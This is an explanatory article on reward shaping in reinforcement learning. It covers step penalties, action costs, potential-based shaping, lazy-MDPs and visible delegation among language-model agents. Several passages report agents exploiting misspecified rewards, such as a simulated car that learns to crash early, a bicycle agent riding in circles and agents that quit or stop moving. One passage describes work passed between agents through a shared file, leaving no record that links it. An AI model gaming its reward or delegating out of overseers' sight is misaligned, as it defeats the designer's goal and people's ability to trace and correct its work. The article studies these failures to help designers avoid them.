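# Reward shaping that makes reinforcement-learning agents act sparingly and delegate visibly

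## Rewards, penalties and delegation in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions give good results. Everything the agent interacts with is called the environment. The environment responds to each action with a new situation and a number, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total future reward. Engineers use the method to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models that search the web, run code and pass work to one another.

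The reward is meant to specify the goal, but designers also use it to influence how the agent reaches that goal. Many subtract a small penalty for each step, action or request to an outside program, so that the agent does no more than the task needs. Some add terms that make an agent delegate tasks to other agents openly, in ways that leave a record. Both kinds of term change the quantity that training maximizes, so they can also change what the agent learns.

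### A small maze

Most of the vocabulary fits into a maze of four squares and an exit:

```
A --- B --- C --- exit
      |
      D
```

A robot starts in square A. On each step it either stays where it is or tries to move one square, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. It receives a reward of 10 for entering the exit and 0 for every other step.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is only the square the robot occupies. The *actions* are the moves, plus staying put. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each one. An *episode* is one run from the start, ending when the robot reaches the exit or after 20 steps.

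What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from some point onward. Designers usually count later rewards for less, by means of a *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the direct route from A takes three steps and has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A robot that first goes into the dead end D and back out needs five steps, and its return falls to about 6.6. With γ = 1, both routes return 10, so the reward does not favour the shorter one.

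The *value of a state* is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. For the policy that heads straight for the exit, C is worth 10, B is worth 9, and A and D are worth 8.1 each. These values depend on the policy. Suppose the robot tosses a coin whenever it is in B, moving on if it gets heads and staying if it gets tails. B is then worth about 8.2 instead of 9.

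The *value of an action* is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. When the outcome of an action is certain, as it is here, the two kinds of value fit together in one line:

value of action a in state s = reward for a + γ × value of the next state

If a robot in B heads straight for the exit after its next action, moving to C is worth 9, staying put is worth 8.1, and going back to A or down into D is worth 7.29. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest value. The robot starts training without these values. Some algorithms estimate them from many episodes and use the estimates to choose actions. Others, called policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy directly, making actions that came before a high return more likely.

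### The task reward and what designers add to it

The *task reward* is the reward for doing what the designer wants done. In the maze, it is the 10 for reaching the exit. A *shaping term* is any reward added to the task reward to influence how the agent learns or behaves. Many authors use "shaping" only for hints that speed up learning, such as a small reward for getting nearer the goal, but the wider sense used here also includes penalties. In potential-based shaping, the added reward depends only on differences in a score assigned to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

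Two ways of penalizing effort are easy to confuse. A *step penalty* is a small, fixed negative reward given at every time step until the episode ends, whatever the agent does in that step. An *action cost* is a negative reward given only when the agent acts. The table shows the total reward for four ways of behaving in the maze, with γ = 1 and both negative rewards set to −1.

| Behaviour | Task reward only | With step penalty | With action cost |
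|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the exit (3 steps) | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Detours through D (5 steps) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Waits two steps, then goes straight | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Never moves (20 steps) | 0 | −20 | 0 |

The step penalty and the action cost both make the detour score worse than the direct route. The step penalty is the same whether the robot waits or moves, and a robot that never moves has the worst total in the table. The action cost doesn't apply to waiting, so a robot that never moves only misses the prize.

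The same contrast appears in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. It can do this only by first backing up the opposite slope to gather speed. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* describes two versions, one with a few fixed actions and one with a continuous throttle (Gymnasium is a library of test problems that succeeded an older one called Gym). In the fixed-action version, which Gym's *Mountain Car* sets out, the car loses 1 on each step on the way to the flag. This is a step penalty, because not accelerating is one of the car's three options and it loses as much by coasting as by driving.

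The continuous version, Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, penalizes actions instead. The penalty at each step is 0.1 times the square of the throttle setting, and the reward for reaching the goal is 100. A step therefore loses 0.1 at full throttle, 0.025 at half throttle and nothing with the engine idle. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Mountaincar* penalizes both time and action, and reports the two penalties separately. The time penalty is 1 for each step, and the action penalty is another 1 for each step on which the car drives forward or in reverse. A designer who simply adds them penalizes a step of coasting by 1 and a step of driving by 2.

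### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers run it inside a program that looks for specially marked requests in the text, carries them out, and returns the results to the model. A request to an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, is a *tool call*. The model takes the place of the policy in the maze example, receiving a description of the situation and producing the next action (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

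*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, divides a model's output into two kinds of action. Ordinary text does not change the outside world. Tool calls and similar commands either fetch new information or change something, such as a file or the position of a character in a game. The survey also contrasts agents with earlier reinforcement learning on language models, where an episode consisted of one prompt and one response. An agent goes through many rounds and sees only part of the state, because most of what matters may be on web pages it has not opened.

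A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, recorded for training. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, receiving the result of each call, until it gives a final answer. A checking function then scores the whole attempt 0 or 1. Other systems split the score. In *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), which trains a model to search for information over many steps, nine tenths of the reward is a task reward that depends on the answer, and one tenth is a small shaping term that depends on whether the rollout follows a prescribed format. A correctly formatted rollout with a wrong answer therefore still receives 0.1.

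Teaching models to use tools by rewarding outcomes is fairly recent. Engineers first wrote examples into the model's instructions or trained the model to imitate recorded sessions. Zhang and colleagues argue that imitation taught models fixed patterns that did not carry over to new situations or help them recover from errors, whereas training on outcomes lets a model work out for itself when to call a tool and which one. But when a long rollout receives only a single score at the end, it is hard to tell which calls contributed to it, and Zhang and colleagues regard that problem as largely unsolved.

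Much of this training compares rollouts with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same question many times (64 in that work). The algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in a group of four succeeds, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success gets a score of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

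GRPO scores each attempt by comparing its reward with those of other attempts at the same task. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the method's drawbacks. An older alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the value of each state, such as each square of the maze. The critic can give separate credit to separate stages of a long attempt. It also uses a good deal of memory and computing time, as *SAPO* notes, and avoiding this is much of GRPO's appeal.

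The distinction between action costs and step penalties also applies to language models. A penalty per tool call is an action cost, because a model that answers directly from what it already knows isn't penalized. A penalty per conversation round is closer to a step penalty, because it applies whether the model called a tool in that round or only reasoned.

### Delegation, visible and invisible

An agent *delegates* when it chooses to have another agent do all or part of a task. In systems built from language models, an *orchestrator* is an agent that mainly divides a task, starts other agents and combines their results. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. An orchestrator and its sub-agents are often copies of the same model with different instructions.

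*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys attempts to train these arrangements. It cites company figures for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 coordinated steps. For its successor, K2.6, the figures are 300 and 4,000. Moonshot says it trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents side by side, but the public documents Zhang examined do not disclose whether either company trains its models to coordinate.

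Zhang's unit of analysis is the *orchestration trace*, which records a team's work as linked events, such as an agent starting a sub-agent, assigning it a task, calling a tool, returning a result or stopping. Readers can use the trace to find out who assigned a piece of work and what came back. However, it records only distinct events, and agents can pass work along without one.

*Visible delegation* is delegation through an explicit act that leaves a record of who gave what to whom. The phrase is a description, not an established term, and researchers who work on the matter speak of traces, logs or auditing. Suppose an orchestrator has to compare the prices of three suppliers. If it issues a command that starts a sub-agent and tells it to find the second supplier's current price, the log holds the time, sender, recipient and instruction, and later the answer. Suppose the orchestrator instead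 writes "second supplier's price still missing" in a file that several agents share, and another agent happens to read it and looks up the price. The work has still passed to another agent, but the log shows only a file edit and a later web search by a different agent, with nothing to connect them.

### What designers want from the added terms

Designers add such terms for two reasons. The first is to save the time, and often money, that a model wastes when it searches for information it could give without searching. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes rewards that favour correct outcomes while discouraging unnecessary calls. The second reason is to record each handover, so that a person who later finds a mistake in the result can trace it to the agent that made it and to the instruction that agent received.

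The added terms may change more of the agent's behaviour than the designer intended. The learning algorithm normally uses the sum of all the rewards, which doesn't separate the reward for the goal from the added terms. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

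Penalties can also make an agent do too little. If the penalty per action in the maze rises from 1 to 4, the direct route earns 10 − 12 = −2 and standing still earns 0, so the best policy is never to leave A. Even a penalty that leaves the goal worth reaching can have this effect while the agent is still exploring. *MountainCarContinuous v0*, a Gym project page on the continuous Mountain Car task, warns that an agent that does not reach the target soon enough will learn that it is better not to move. Such an agent has lost reward for every push of the engine and has not yet received the 100 points for reaching the top. Rewarding delegation carries a similar risk, since an orchestrator rewarded for each sub-agent it starts may start sub-agents that have nothing useful to do.

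## How a constant penalty per step changes the best policy

### Two reasons to penalize time

A step penalty favours short routes, as in the four-square maze. A discount factor below 1 does too, but a penalty is easier to set because the designer chooses directly how much task reward to subtract for each step.

The other reason is exploration. For example, a robot might be in a corridor of 20 squares with two unmarked buttons in each. One button moves it forward a square, and the other sends it back to the start. If the only reward is at the far end, the robot's value estimates all stay at zero until it first gets there. Until then it presses buttons at random, and it needs about two million presses on average to get 20 right in a row. With a penalty of 1 per press, each press lowers the estimate for the button the robot has just tried, so on its next visit to that square it presses the untried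 button, which has the higher estimate.

Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that the effect is general. Earlier work had concluded that an agent with no prior knowledge could need exponentially many steps to find a goal, even when actions have deterministic outcomes, unless designers extended the learning method. Koenig and Simmons showed that the plain methods become tractable if the designer either penalizes every action or changes the agent's initial value estimates. Changing the initial estimates helps exploration just as much and leaves the reward unchanged.

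In *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2002) call the two ways of posing such a task the action-penalty and goal-reward representations. Their penalty applies to every action on the way to the goal, so for an agent that acts at every step, it is a step penalty rather than an action cost.

### When quitting pays

A task often has more than one way to end. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and lies 30 steps away, and another exit, worth nothing, lies 2 steps away. With γ = 1 and a penalty of c per step, the totals are:

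going to the goal: 1 − 30c
quitting: −2c

Quitting gives a higher total than fetching the prize when 28c is more than 1. This happens when the penalty per step, c, is more than 1/28, or about 3.6% of the prize.

That assumes the agent always succeeds. If an attempt takes 30 steps and succeeds with probability p, its expected total reward is p − 30c, and quitting is better whenever p is below 28c.

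| Penalty per step | Quitting wins if the chance of success is below |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 28% |
| 0.02 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 84% |
| 0.036 | 100% (quitting always wins) |

As a designer raises the penalty, the agent gives up the hardest tasks first, and long tasks early too. If the goal were 100 steps away, a penalty of 0.01 would make quitting the better choice at any chance of success below 98%. When failed attempts end early, it is worth trying tasks with a lower chance of success. With a penalty of 0.01 and failed attempts that end after 10 steps instead of 30, the minimum chance of success that justifies trying in the original example falls from 28% to 10%.

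Quitting is sometimes the right choice. If each step really uses resources worth a hundredth of a success to the designer, the agent should drop a 30-step task with a 20% chance of success. Quitting is a problem when the designer added the penalty only to discourage wasted steps, or when the chance of success, p, is low only because the agent hasn't learned yet. At the start of training, p may be close to zero for every task, so almost any penalty favours quitting. An agent that always quits gets no practice, so p stays low.

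### Speed against risk

The penalty also affects how much risk an agent takes on the way. Russell and Norvig work through an example in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The robot starts at S, and # is a wall:

```
.   .   .   +1
.   #   .   −1
S   .   .   .
```

The squares marked +1 and −1 end the episode with those rewards. The robot moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is. Rewards are not discounted. Every other square gives the same small reward, normally −0.04, and the best policy depends on the value of that reward.

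| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and risks slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Takes the long way round from the third square of the bottom row |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk of slipping into −1 |
| Above 0 | Stays away from both exits |

Other policies are best in the gaps. (Solving the chapter's equations again moves two of the boundaries slightly, from −1.6284 to −1.6497 and from −0.4278 to −0.4526.)

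Under the mildest penalties, a robot in the square just left of the −1 exit pushes against the central wall. From there it can slip only up or down, never into the exit, and it takes five tries on average to leave the square. At a penalty of 0.02 per step, those tries reduce its total reward by 0.1, which is less than it would lose by risking the −1. At a penalty of 0.1 per step, the robot walks straight past the −1 exit. A designer who raises the penalty to stop the robot wasting time therefore also accepts a greater risk that it will end up in that exit.

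### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Designers can also try to speed an agent up by rewarding progress towards the goal. In 1998, this led a simulated bicycle to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The same fault can occur on a line of squares. Suppose the goal is a few steps ahead and worth 100, each step has a penalty of 1, and each step towards the goal earns an extra 3. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so moving back and forth gains 1 every two steps. Without a time limit or discounting, this eventually earns more than reaching the goal, however large the goal's reward is.

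Subtracting 3 for every step away from the goal fixes this. A step forward and a step back then add up to −2, the penalty for two steps, so the agent no longer gains by looping.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* turns this repair into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′:

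F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, this addition does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potentials the designer chose. The potential must be zero in any state where an episode ends. If γ = 1, every policy must also be certain to reach such a state eventually.

The quickest proof adds up the extra rewards over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

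The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, so the whole sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run ends in s_T, the potential there is zero, so the first term disappears. If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the term also disappears because γᵀ approaches zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

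The 1999 proof works with action values instead. It starts from the equation that links an action's value under an optimal policy to the value of the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for the shaped task, so each action's shaped value is its old value minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the actions keep their order. This relation holds for any policy, so shaping also leaves nearly optimal policies nearly optimal.

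The theorem has a converse. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, without assumptions about the task's rewards and transitions, only shaping equivalent to this form is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The quitting example showed that a step penalty can change the best policy, so the penalty must depart from this form somewhere.

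### The hidden bonus for ending

It departs on the last step. To see this, choose the dullest potential there is, the same number k in every state where the episode continues, and zero where it ends. The added rewards are then:

ordinary step: γk − k = −(1 − γ)k
last step: 0 − k = −k

The first line is a constant penalty of c = (1 − γ)k. The second is a much larger charge for ending the episode. A designer who adds a bare step penalty subtracts only c on the last step, not k, and the difference is

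k − (1 − γ)k = γk

A bare step penalty is therefore equivalent to harmless shaping plus a bonus of γk for ending the episode, however it ends. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, k is 1 and the bonus is 0.99. If the goal is worth 1 without the bonus, an exit that was worth nothing becomes worth almost as much as the goal was.

The k in these formulas is the discounted sum of all the penalties the agent would collect if the episode never ended, c/(1 − γ). Ending the episode spares the agent what is left of that sum, which acts as a bonus for ending. The bonus grows as the discount factor approaches 1. With γ = 0.999 and the same penalty of 0.01, it is 9.99. In the example with the goal 30 steps away, a penalty of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, quitting is better when the chance of success is below about 32%. With the same discount factor but no penalty, the agent would try at any chance above zero.

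In a task that never ends, no policy collects the bonus. A controller that runs a building's heating indefinitely loses k in total whatever it does, so the constant doesn't affect its best policy. Müller and Kudenko observe that adding any constant to the reward amounts to using a constant potential. They also point out that an earlier analysis of such constants left out the requirement that the potential be zero at the end. Without that requirement, adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends.

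The requirement follows from how the sum cancels. Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the last one, so the agent keeps the potential of the final state. If a designer bases potentials on closeness to the goal and forgets to set them to zero at the end of an episode, an agent that falls into a pit beside the goal keeps nearly the full potential of the goal. Müller and Kudenko apply the same requirement to training runs that a time limit cuts short.

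### Agents that end the episode early

If ending an episode carries a bonus, some agents should learn to end it badly. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly and always maximizes expected reward. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and prove that for this agent, death is equivalent to staying forever in a state with reward 0.

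Two main results follow. If rewards are never negative, and some available action leads to a positive return, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive has a negative value and dying has a value of 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one exists. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse the agent's behavior, although the proof needs rewards strictly below zero. The usual rule that adding a constant to the reward does not change the best policy fails here because the value of death stays at 0. Martin and colleagues note that a designer can restore the rule by giving death an explicit reward. They also warn that agents people can build may behave differently from this one, which no computer could run.

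A small driving project ran into this problem in practice. *Reward Redesign*, an undated page of its documentation, describes a simulated car that was meant to keep a steady speed and distance in traffic on a ring road. The reward was the sum of three penalties, for wrong speed, wrong spacing and harsh control, so it was never above zero. At first the simulator's own safety system overrode the agent on 99.1% of steps, and the agent learned to accelerate all the time. When the developers switched that system off, the agent learned to crash early.

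Crashing early lost the car much less reward than driving for the full episode. The car lost about 0.5 per step, or 2,500 over a full episode of 5,000 steps, and a collision had a penalty of 1, so a car that crashed at step 100 lost only about 51. Discounting would not have fixed this. With γ = 0.99, the hidden bonus for ending the episode would be 49.5, far more than the collision penalty.

The developers considered a larger collision penalty, but the right size would have depended on the episode's length and the scale of the other rewards. They also tried treating a crash as an interruption, so that the learning algorithm filled in an estimate of the remaining rewards. They judged that this added complexity without removing the incentive.

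Reward functions in published driving research have a related problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers and examined the reward functions of ten in detail. They compared an imaginary trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher total. Step penalties can produce that ranking because they accumulate while the car stands still, but so can rewards for the progress the car makes before it crashes. The count is evidence that designers often overlook how their reward functions rank different endings, but it does not measure the effect of step penalties alone.

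Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before staying parked earned more reward on average than driving. If a successful trip is worth 100, a crash −900 and parking 0, the break-even point is one crash in ten trips. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving would have earned more than parking for a car that crashed 4,666 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

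### Remedies and their limits

A designer who wants only faster learning has alternatives to a bare step penalty. One is to start the agent's value estimates higher, as Koenig and Simmons's result suggests, though Müller and Kudenko note that this is hard when a neural network produces the estimates. Another is potential-based shaping. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, because the shaped reward is then zero on average for every optimal action and negative on average for every other action. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues explain in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) that an agent with that potential would only have to look one step ahead.

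A designer who already knew those values would have little need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. For a grid on which moves succeed 80% of the time and each step has a penalty of 1, the 1999 paper used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Devidze and colleagues add that the ideal potential attaches a reward to nearly every state, which makes the reward function hard for a person to read. A reward function that rewards only a few hand-picked subgoals is easier to read but often changes the best policy.

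The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, and an agent can take a long time to learn it. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid. It learned quickly when its value estimates started at zero, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

Small improvements can also earn a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, this happens when a step raises the potential by less than about 0.5. Müller and Kudenko correct for such mismatches by adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. But the constant then affects the reward for the last step all at once, which early in training can lead the agent to seek any ending or to avoid every ending, including the goal. They consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks in which it matters which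 ending the agent reaches.

Potential-based shaping cannot make the best policy faster, because it leaves that policy unchanged. Subtracting k on the last step would remove the bonus for quitting, but it would also remove any preference for speed that the discount factor did not already supply. A designer who wants the agent to finish sooner than the task reward alone would lead it to has to accept a different best policy and can only try to choose how it differs.

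One way to keep the agent from quitting early is to penalize time only when it succeeds, as in BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow instructions such as "go to the red ball". *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives BabyAI's reward as 1 − 0.9t/H for succeeding at step t with a time limit of H, and 0 for failing. The slowest success still earns 0.1, so quitting never beats an attempt with some chance of success. However, the agent gains nothing by recognizing a hopeless task early, and may use up all its time on it. It may also take risks to save time, because a very quick route with a 50% chance of success is worth almost 0.5 on average, more than the 0.1 for a certain route that uses the full time limit.

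*ELLA* covers a different addition to the reward, bonuses for completing smaller tasks on the way to a larger one. The method subtracts all the bonuses at the end of a successful run, so success is worth the same as it would be without them. Subtracting them from failed runs too would satisfy the theory, but those runs would then return nothing and the agent would learn little from them. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore leave the bonuses in failed runs and make each one small enough that a failed run cannot outscore an optimal one. Agents learned faster in several of the six test environments, but gained little on the most varied instructions and nothing where the small tasks were about as hard as the large one.

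A third approach removes the reward for failing by letting the episode continue after a failure. If the crashed car had kept losing 0.5 per step until step 5,000, crashing at step 100 would not have reduced its total penalty. Koenig and Liu analyse a similar case, in which a robot can fall down a staircase and never get out. If some plan is certain to reach the goal, then with a step penalty and no discounting, the plan with the highest expected reward is also certain to reach it, because a stuck robot keeps losing reward forever.

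The guarantee fails with discounting. At a penalty of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, a robot that is stuck forever loses 1 in total. A safe route of 60 steps loses about 0.45. The stairs take 10 steps, with a one-in-five chance that the robot falls and gets stuck, and lose about 0.28 on average, so the robot takes the stairs. Koenig and Liu propose deleting certain states from the problem before planning, which eliminates the effect.

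*Reward Redesign* makes every reward positive. It subtracts the car's total penalty from the worst possible total and divides the result by that worst total, so perfect driving earns 1 and the worst driving earns 0. A crash gives 0 and forfeits everything the car could still have earned, however long the episode is. This suits a car on a ring road, which has no destination. In a task with a destination, it creates the opposite fault, because the agent earns more the longer it delays arriving. The last row of the grid table shows this case, in which the robot avoids both exits.

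Whichever remedy a designer chooses, the comparison that Knox and colleagues made takes a few minutes and needs no training. The designer writes down a few possible runs, such as a slow success, a quick failure, an immediate exit and a wait until time runs out, and works out the total reward for each. If a worse run earns more than a better one, a better learning algorithm will only find the wrong policy sooner. Knox and colleagues also advise keeping the task reward separate from any shaping. Of the papers they examined closely, eight used shaping, and none described the two separately. The comparison cannot reveal whether a trained agent has given up on a task because its chance of success was low. Finding that out requires testing the agent.

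## Pricing the choice between acting and handing over

An action cost penalizes the agent only when it acts, so its effect depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. In the four-square maze, the robot stayed where it was. In many machines, something else takes over, such as an older control program or a human driver. The *default policy* is the behaviour that runs when the agent does not take control. Where there is one, an action cost penalizes the agent for overriding it.

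In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) turned this arrangement into a general method. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task: its states, actions and rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A lazy-MDP adds a lazy action, which lets the default policy choose the move for that step. Every other action incurs a fixed penalty, η (eta). The agent decides at each step, so it can hand over control and take it back any number of times. A lazy-MDP is still an MDP, so ordinary learning algorithms work on it unchanged.

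### The threshold for taking control

Let V(s′) be the value of the next state in the lazy version of the task, with all later charges already subtracted. If the agent chooses action a itself, the value of that choice is

Q(s, a) = reward for a − η + γ × expected V(s′)

If it chooses the lazy action, the default policy picks a with its own probabilities, and there is no charge. Each Q(s, a) has already had η subtracted, so the value of the lazy action is the average of Q(s, a) over the default's choices, with η added back:

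value of the lazy action = average Q under the default + η

Taking control is therefore better exactly when

highest Q − average Q under the default > η

Jacq and colleagues call the left-hand side the lazy-gap. It measures how much the agent would lose by leaving this one step to the default and behaving optimally afterwards. (One corollary in their paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the proofs lead to the rule given here.)

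Suppose a robot has to go through a corridor and then over a narrow bridge to reach a goal worth 10. Each takes one step, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. In the corridor, the default policy moves the robot forward half the time and otherwise keeps it in place. On the bridge, the default policy gets the robot across safely 80% of the time. Otherwise the robot falls off, which ends the episode with no reward.

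On the bridge, crossing under its own control is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to the robot after the penalty η = 1, and leaving the crossing to the default is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot takes control because the difference before the penalty, 10 − 8 = 2, is greater than η.

In the corridor, a step forward leads to a state worth 9, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 before the charge and 7.1 after it. If the robot leaves the corridor to the default, the value V satisfies

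V = 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V

which gives about 7.36. The gap is 8.1 − 7.36 = 0.74, less than η, so the robot lets the default carry it through the corridor. Other charges give other policies:

| Charge η | In the corridor | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.76 | Takes control | Takes control |
| 0.76 to 2 | Leaves it to the default | Takes control |
| Above 2 | Leaves it to the default | Leaves it to the default |

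Without any charge, leaving one corridor step to the default would lose 0.45 on average. The boundary is higher, at 0.76, because defaulting often only postpones the charge. Half the time the robot is still in the corridor and has to make the same move later. Defaulting once therefore saves 0.595η instead of a full η, and this saving equals the 0.45 loss when η is 0.45 ÷ 0.595, or about 0.76.

When the penalty is above 2, the robot never takes control and never incurs the penalty, but it falls off the bridge in one run out of five.

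### Choosing the charge and the default

A useful penalty for acting lies between a lower limit, below which the agent never defaults, and an upper limit, above which it always does. Jacq and colleagues derived formulas for both. The upper limit is the largest gap in any state when the default policy also makes all the later decisions. A designer can estimate this limit before training by running the default policy to measure the values of its actions. The lower limit depends on the best policy for the original task, which the designer usually has to approximate by training an agent.

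Under a step penalty, an agent can stop the penalties only by ending the episode. A lazy agent can also stop them by handing over to the default policy, so it has less reason to end the episode early. The harm from an excessive penalty therefore depends on how well the default policy performs by itself.

The default also determines what we can learn from a record of the agent's choices. The agent takes control in states where the choice of action matters a good deal if the default acts at random, and in states where the default is weak if it is a competent but flawed program. Jacq and colleagues built a grid with three rivers in which the default was optimal everywhere except on the bridges, where it moved at random. The reward was −100 for falling into the water and +1 for reaching the goal. For any penalty for taking control up to the upper limit, the optimal agent took control only on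 the bridges.

A random default can also help exploration. In another of their grids, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. As the charge rose from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent's control shrank to the passages between rooms and the squares near the treasure. They then put an apple in the first room that gave a reward of 0.1 and ended the episode when taken. An ordinary learner settled for the apple. With a charge of 0.03, the agent kept wandering at random after finding the apple and eventually learned to reach the treasure. The useful range was narrow, though, and with a charge of 0.05, which had worked without the apple, the agent never took control at all.

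### Results in Atari games

Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on Atari 2600 games. Their learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and the default policy pressed buttons at random. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the agent took control only moments before the ball arrived. In Bowling, it took control to aim and returned to the default once the ball was rolling and its actions no longer had any effect.

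To measure the effect on scores, they chose six games in which exploration is hard and trained agents with charges from 0.005 to 0.2. The comparison was with an ordinary DQN that controls every step. In most of the games, reducing the share of steps under the agent's control lowered the score only moderately. The most favourable results were:

| Game | Steps the agent controlled | Score relative to ordinary DQN |
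|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | Under 10% | Almost 100% |
| Private Eye | 20% | Over 100% |
| Zaxxon | Under 30% | 80% |

In Frostbite, agents given a small penalty for acting scored twice as high as ordinary DQN. Each figure averages only three training runs, and ordinary DQN plays Gravitar and Private Eye badly, so matching its score in those games shows little. The results are better evidence that many steps in these games need no deliberate choice than that the penalty makes agents play well.

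A further experiment used a better default, a DQN that performed half as well as a fully trained one. Across 60 games with a charge of 0.05, the lazy agents improved faster than agents trained from scratch, and more steadily than agents that continued training from the default network. Their final scores were no higher than those of agents trained from scratch. They scored higher when the researchers picked the best charge for each game, but choosing the charge after seeing the scores biases the comparison in the method's favor.

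### Charging robots for energy

A robot's motors can run at any power, so a designer can penalize the energy they use instead of applying a fixed penalty per action. The robot's default is then to stand still with its motors nearly idle.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 for each metre it covers. Standing uses 20 watts, and walking at v metres per second uses 60 + 80v² watts. If the charge per joule is w, the robot's reward per second is

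walking: v − w(60 + 80v²)
standing: −20w

The best walking speed is 1/(160w), so it falls as the energy penalty w rises. However slowly the robot walks, it uses at least 40 watts more than it does standing, and when w is high enough, the distance covered no longer makes up for the penalty on that extra power.

| Charge per joule | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | Walks at 1.56 m/s |
| 0.006 | Walks at 1.04 m/s |
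| 0.008 | Walks at 0.78 m/s |
| 0.009 | Stands still |

As a designer raises the charge in small steps, the robot first becomes slower and more economical, and then stops moving altogether. This happens at a charge of about 0.0088, when the robot is still walking at 0.71 metres per second.

A robot that is still learning stops trying to walk at a much lower charge than a trained one. If it moves at 0.2 metres per second while using 140 watts, a charge of 0.004 gives it a reward of −0.36 per second for trying and −0.08 for standing still. A trained robot under the same charge would earn 0.54 per second. At a charge of 0.001, the beginner earns 0.06 for trying and −0.02 for standing still, so it has a reason to practise. The designer can start at 0.001 and raise the charge once the robot walks well.

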